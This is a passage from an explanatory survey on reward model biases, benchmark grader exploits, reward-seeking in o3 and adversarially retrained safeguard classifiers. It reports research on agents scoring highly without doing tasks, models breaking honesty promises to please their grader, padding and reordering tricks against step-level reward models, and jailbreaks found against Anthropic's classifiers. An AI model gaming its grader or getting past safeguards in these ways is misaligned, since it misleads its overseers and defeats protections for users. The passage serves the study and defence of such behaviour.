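Sensitivity fell for eight of the nine biases that apply to these models and barely changed for the ninth. Zhou and colleagues credit larger and better-curated training data. This is evidence against the idea that improving a reward model always moves its biases elsewhere. The figures for the newer version may overstate its remaining bias, because 288 of its judgments changed from right to wrong and 243 changed from wrong to right, so many of the changes were probably noise.

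Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on new examples in which the worse answer has an appealing but irrelevant feature. These examples and a different training objective together lowered the average sensitivity of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.3% to 12.2%. The model's agreement with the correct labels fell slightly, from 60.9% to 58.3%, on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, but rose slightly on three other general tests.

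After this training, the reward model was right more often on the altered pairs (80.5%) than on the originals (75.5%), which suggests that the correction may have gone too far. Before it, the model was right on 56.9% of the altered pairs and 77.0% of the originals. The model may have learned that citations and confident phrases indicate a bad answer, which would be the old artifact in reverse. The sensitivity measure could not detect this, because most of the altered test pairs also put such features in the worse answer. Alternatively, the altered pairs may have been easier than the originals, because the researchers kept rewritten pairs only if a strong language model agreed with the human choice. Adding the same features to the better answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

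### Reward models that score each step

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which gives a language model more detailed feedback but also creates more places for errors. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, and added expressions of confidence, none of which should affect a solution's correctness.

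Padding can raise a score through simple arithmetic. If a model averages the scores of k steps and somebody adds m redundant ones, the average changes by

(m / (k + m)) × (average of the added steps − average of the original steps)

For example, adding two steps that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average score from 0.6 to 0.7. Padding lowers the average if the added steps score below the original average.

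The table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than 10%, and how much it weakened the correlation between scores and correctness:

| Reward model | Original correlation | Score raised by padding | Score raised by reordering | Correlation lost to padding | Correlation lost to reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 22% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 12% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
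| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.43 | 48% | 22% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.40 | 39% | 15% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 2% | 1% | none | none |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork were more sensitive to the order of steps, while Qwen and DeepSeek were more sensitive to padding. Expressions of confidence affected the correlations much less. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores had little to do with correctness in the first place. A developer who switched from Qwen to Skywork to avoid rewarding padding would get a model more sensitive to the order of steps.

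The figures for reordering may be somewhat too high, because some of the reordered solutions are probably invalid and a reward model may be right to score those differently. People checked 500 of the changed solutions and found that reordering had made 11.3% of the relevant ones invalid. The researchers removed such cases, but they excluded only 313 of the original 5,000 solutions for any reason.

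Shihab and colleagues also tried three defenses on Math-Shepherd. Subtracting points for length helped detect padding but not reordering, the other main weakness, because reordering leaves the length unchanged. Checking for unusually high scores failed because most manipulated solutions still scored in the normal range. Combining the reward model with a language model that judged the whole solution worked best, but detection rates were still modest.

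### Scoring programs that can be patched

Some graders are ordinary computer programs. Benchmarks for AI agents, which do tasks such as fixing software or using websites, often run one at the end to check whether the agent succeeded. An agent can sometimes score high by exploiting a flaw in that program instead of doing the task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack to find such flaws in benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark calculates its scores, look for eight types of flaw, and test whether it can get a high score without solving any tasks. On ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws, including answers the agent could access, poor separation between agent and grader, and scoring that relied on results the agent could alter. It reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten.

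Another coding agent then patched the flaws, and BenchJack attacked again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack could look for new ones, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, remained highly vulnerable, though both would have looked fixed if BenchJack had rerun only the old exploits.

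The researchers continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks on which a first patch had worked well. After three rounds of patching, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. This is the clearest case of convergence among these experiments, because BenchJack could look for different flaws in each round and still found fewer. The result is limited because the researchers chose these four benchmarks after seeing that the first patch worked, and because the same kind of coding agent did both the attacking and the patching. A stronger attacker might still find flaws in WebArena and OSWorld.

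Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original design. If an agent works in the same environment as the program that grades it, blocking one exploit leaves many others. Patching the existing code cannot separate the two, so the benchmark needs a new structure. The type of flaw alone does not predict which benchmarks can be fixed. The main type of flaw in both OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified was that they relied on results the agent could alter, but only OSWorld became secure.

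An agent can affect the result of a well-isolated scoring program through only a limited number of routes. Developers can inspect and close each route, then rerun the exploit to check the repair, which usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A learned reward model has no such limit, because any combination of words can affect its score. Retraining it to correct one error also changes its scores for other answers, perhaps including some that nobody will test. Many graders combine both types. WebArena, for instance, uses a language model to judge some answers, and patching the surrounding program doesn't remove that model's biases.

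### When the model learns to predict its grader

Even a grader with few errors can train a model to work out what the grader rewards and do that, instead of what the model's developers want. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through unintended actions. A model that considers cheating on a software test but refrains because the grader would detect it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It behaves correctly, but it might cheat if it believed the grader would miss the cheating.

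Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because the two motives lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one behavior and the developers or users want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If a behavior is more common in the copy trained to believe the grader rewards it, the model is following the grader more than the developers or users.

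The documents had to describe both parties' preferences, because when they described only one, models often inferred that the other party wanted the same thing. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognize the test and act accordingly. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

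They then applied it to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
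| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference from the grader. The late version therefore mostly followed the grader, whether that meant honesty or dishonesty. Across 14 coding tests, o3's programming style also shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences during training. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to all the documents.

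These results come from one model's training and may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result doesn't show what caused the increase in o3.

Reward-seeking is harder to remove than an ordinary artifact. Researchers can weaken a length bias by adding long answers that deserve low scores, but they can't add an example in which doing what the grader rewards earns a low reward, because the grader sets the reward. Predicting the grader correctly therefore works in every training example, however often developers improve the grader. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues warn that a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

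*Physics of RL*, a post that describes a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

To see why, take a simplified example in which a model gets 1,000 training attempts, divided equally among ten kinds of task. Training has 100 chances to reinforce a habit that helps with only one kind, but 1,000 chances to reinforce a general strategy that helps with all of them. With 100 kinds of task, the habit gets only ten chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which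 could help test such arguments.

Reward-seeking and doing what the developers want are both general strategies, so varied training alone doesn't explain why a model would switch to reward-seeking. Reward-seeking earns more reward only when the grader rewards something the developers did not intend. Correcting the grader's errors should therefore reduce this advantage, but where the grader is already right, training favors neither motive.

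## Safeguard classifiers retrained on their own errors

A safeguard classifier screens the requests that users send to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Users who want a blocked answer can keep rewording their request until one version gets through. This puts the classifier under pressure similar to what a reward model faces from the language model it trains.

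The classifier's false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks. Most classifiers give each text a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the classifier blocks a text. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful texts but blocks more harmless ones.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a tiny false-positive rate adds up. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier misses 5% of those:

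| False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 84% |
| 0.38% | 950 | 38,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 950 | 500,000 | 99.8% |

Developers can try to lower both error rates by retraining the classifier on its mistakes:

1. Collect harmful texts that the classifier missed and harmless texts that it blocked, either from real use or from red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.
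2. Have other people check the labels.
3. Add the texts to the training data and retrain the classifier.
4. Choose a new threshold and start again with the new classifier.

Retraining a safeguard classifier on its own errors is a form of dynamic adversarial data collection. It needs both the harmful texts that the classifier missed and the harmless texts that it flagged. If developers add only the missed harmful texts, the classifier can learn to treat ordinary words in them as signs of harm.

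### Three rounds of offensive messages

The first experiments with this loop used classifiers that are now outdated, so the changes in error rates between rounds matter more than the exact rates. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn five points and had two tries for each. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

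The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then to 1.6. They wrote new messages in each round, with a suggested topic half of the time, so retraining must have helped against new messages, not only those already collected. From the second round on, workers had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one, but this made little difference because fewer than 1% of their messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

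Results on the third round's test messages also suggest that the protection carried over to later attacks. A classifier retrained only on the first round's attacks caught 22 of these 100 messages, while one retrained on equally many ordinary offensive messages caught seven. The next classifier, trained on two rounds of attacks, missed all 100 because workers had written them to fool it. After retraining, the classifier therefore missed 22 messages that the earlier version had caught, though random differences between training runs could explain some of these.

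The researchers then had workers continue a conversation, where context alone can make a reply offensive. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, even though the classifier had trained on all three earlier rounds. That score implies that about a third of their messages got past the classifier, but the paper's appendix gives the share as 77%. By either figure, the classifier did worse than in the third round, when 18% got past it.

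The loop also had a cost. All the new attack messages were offensive, and the harmless examples that the researchers mixed in came from friendly small talk. Nobody collected harmless messages that the classifier had blocked. On the original Wikipedia comments, misses fell with each round but false alarms rose. For 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are offensive, the paper's results work out as follows:

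| Classifier | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 185 | 141 |
| After round 1 | 157 | 230 |
| After round 2 | 146 | 311 |
| After round 3 | 139 | 346 |

After three rounds of retraining, the classifier caught about 45 more offensive comments and flagged about 205 more harmless ones. Some of this shift may come from the threshold, which the researchers adjusted to suit the new examples.

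### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) collected both kinds of mistakes. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote about 41,000 texts, some hateful and some harmless, for RoBERTa classifiers to label. From the second round on, half of the texts were earlier ones with small edits that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council.

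The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the two labels, on each round's test set:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| With round 1 added | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round's data greatly improved the classifier's score on that round and somewhat improved its score on the second, but didn't help on the third or fourth. Adding the second round's data raised the scores on the third and fourth rounds by about 14 points each, before the classifier had trained on any text from those rounds. Adding the third round's data raised the score on the fourth by only one point.

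More varied data probably contributed more to the jump than the number of rounds did. A classifier trained on the second round alone scored 77.4 on the third round and 74.9 on the fourth, about as well as one trained on everything up to that point. The second round introduced the edited texts, and the researchers had also given annotators a list of weaknesses known from earlier studies.

The error rates on newly written texts also leveled off:

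| Round | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 31.7% |

False alarms fell by almost two-thirds overall, while misses stopped falling after the second round. One reason may be that the hateful texts became subtler, with implicit abuse rising from 15% of them in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Annotators wrote the edits without seeing the classifier's response, so the first round isn't fully comparable with the others.

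The loop created new artifacts. By the second round, some annotators were reusing fixed sentence patterns and changing only the group they named. Classifiers learn such sentences easily, and the researchers banned them. In that round, the classifier also scored substantially lower on texts by annotators who were not in its training data, so it had partly learned individual writers' habits.

Annotators also agreed less on the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Subtle abuse is harder to agree on, but some of the later mistakes may also come from debatable labels.

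The researchers also tested the classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the last one, which got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right. After the first round, though, the classifier got 91% of hateful cases right but only 67% of harmless ones, a lower share than before. Almost two-thirds of that round's texts were hateful, and the researchers had counted its data five times in training, which probably made the classifier too quick to label text hateful. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because it covers some of the same weaknesses as the list that annotators received in round 2.

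### A filter for injuries in stories

A classifier that guards against a catastrophe has to be right nearly every time. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with a harmless substitute task. Their classifier screened a language model's story continuations and had to reject any in which a character was injured. The researchers attacked it in three rounds, with a different method in each. First, people wrote 1,492 examples by hand. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which produced 12,514 more. Finally, people wrote 4,904 with the help of a tool that suggested edits. Each time the researchers added these examples to the training set, they removed an equal number of ordinary ones to keep its size constant.

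Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a mistake in the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Finding a mistake with the tool took longer for each successive classifier, even those not yet trained on tool-assisted examples, so the earlier rounds had given some protection against a new kind of attack. But a determined attacker would still find about 18 mistakes in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

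In the same experiment, texts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often. Retraining had therefore not created most of the remaining weaknesses, which had been there from the start but were missed in the earlier rounds.

The mistakes that contractors found also became less serious, according to one researcher who rated ten per classifier without knowing which classifier had made each one. But when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they still found more blatant injuries that the classifiers missed. The contractors' results probably understate what a more skilled attacker could do.

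In a test on 100,033 ordinary continuations, the original classifier and each retrained version missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. They missed so few because the threshold was very low, which also made them reject about a quarter of the harmless continuations. The rejections hardly affected the quality of the stories because a story generator can write another sentence, but a chatbot can't replace a user's harmless question when the classifier blocks it.

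### Training data from written rules

Anthropic, which makes Claude, generates most of the training data for its safeguard classifiers instead of waiting for mistakes to accumulate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Developers write a constitution, a list of rules about what is permitted and forbidden. For instance, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes requests and answers of both kinds, and automatic translation and rephrasing add variety. Automated red teaming adds attacks, and the researchers include harmless texts from contractors to reduce false alarms. If a new danger emerges, they can change the rules and generate new data.

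The researchers first tested a prototype with separate classifiers for requests and answers. Red teamers, offered prizes of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly all such questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The most successful participant got answers to six questions in detail similar to the unprotected model's.

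The prototype also refused 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied. Under the same weapons rules, refusals fell to about 1.74%. A version whose rules covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With these classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them.

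The red teamers did not attack either of the improved versions, so the versions with low refusal rates did not undergo the thousands of hours of human testing. Anthropic wrote in a later summary that participants in a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. The 2025 paper reports none, so the summary may refer to a different program or use a different standard.

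### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a first-generation system with three successors. The first successor replaces the original's two separate classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the request. The second adds a classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange and forwards only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The third uses a probe for the first stage, a linear classifier that reads numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For suspicious exchanges, this system combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's.

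The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions:

| System | Compute cost of the safeguard | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
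| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, and Anthropic reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The differences in robustness are less certain because red teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If a system were as vulnerable as the first generation, they would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The comparison still depends on the red teamers' skill, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes along the way.

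Red teamers found no universal jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the two-stage system's bounty program found none either, but experts outside the program later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's result could therefore also depend on who has attacked it.

Part of the improvement did not come from retraining on mistakes. The researchers used their standard request classifier to judge requests and answers together, without training it specially for this. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities still fell by about half, though the newer system was guarding a different Claude model. A classifier that sees only the answer has the same limitation as a partial-input baseline, because it can't use information in the request, however many of its past mistakes developers add to the training data.

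The probe instead helps because its scores on attacks were less correlated with the stronger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the stronger classifier therefore corrected more mistakes, which fits the theoretical finding that shared mistakes limit what a vote among classifiers can achieve.

The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the first-generation system to 0.05% for the final one, but the 0.38% was measured under a different set of rules and on a different sample of traffic. In the newer comparison, the first-generation system's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

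### Harmless requests with alarming words

A classifier trained on harmful requests may learn to block harmless ones that share their words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process. If "kill" appears mostly in harmful training examples, the classifier can learn to use the word as a shortcut for detecting harm.

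An artifact can also be a harmless phrase. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies language models that refuse requests themselves, without a separate classifier. It removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and treats what is left as a possible trigger. For example, if many harmful examples begin with "Give me step-by-step instructions for", a model can learn to refuse requests because of that phrase. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to such triggers than the harmless requests they accepted.

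Over-refusal tests measure the problem with harmless requests that look dangerous. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses one called NotInject, whose prompts contain words typical of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The more of these words a prompt contained, the more often some classifiers blocked it:

| Classifier | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
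| Granite | 1.8% | | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages represent small numbers of prompts. Granite blocked two prompts with one trigger word and 12 with three, out of 113 in each group. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a classifier that never blocked anything would also score 0%, and a low score means little without the false-negative rate.

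Correcting the artifact can make a classifier miss more harmful requests. Suppose "kill" appears in 900 harmful and 100 harmless training requests. In a simple linear classifier, the word then adds about log(9), or 2.2, to a request's score for harm. If the rest of a harmful request looks innocent and contributes −1, the total is 1.2, and the classifier blocks it. If developers add 800 harmless requests containing "kill", the word becomes equally common in both kinds and adds nothing to the score. The total falls to −1, and the classifier lets through a harmful request that it had blocked only because of the shortcut. If developers add 2,600 harmless requests instead, the word becomes evidence that a request is harmless.

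The classifier can avoid such misses if it learns to recognize harm in other ways. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier did this on HateCheck, where its accuracy rose by 26 points on harmless cases and by four points on hateful ones between the first and last rounds of retraining. The result was less favorable on newly written texts. Between the second and third rounds, false alarms fell by 18 points while misses rose by five, though the hateful texts had also become subtler.

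Recent classifiers can block fairly few harmless prompts while missing fairly few harmful ones. XSTest, another over-refusal test, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* blocked 4.8% of the harmless prompts. A newer one, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), blocked 4.0%, or two fewer prompts. Its F1 score of 95.26% implies that it missed nine of the harmful ones. These results compare finished classifiers, so they don't show how many misses result from correcting a particular trigger word.

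Retraining a classifier on its errors is riskier when some labels are wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual review of a safeguard classifier's errors on five benchmarks. In a notable share of the apparent false alarms, the label was debatable and flagging the text was defensible. Retraining the classifier on all its supposed false alarms would also teach it to let some harmful texts through.

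### Screened training data and paused releases

Developers also screen language models' training data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave harmfully.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with the pace of development. Its chief executive announced the pause in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A safeguard classifier's error rate that was low enough for one model may be too high for the next, because a missed request can do more damage when a more capable model answers it.
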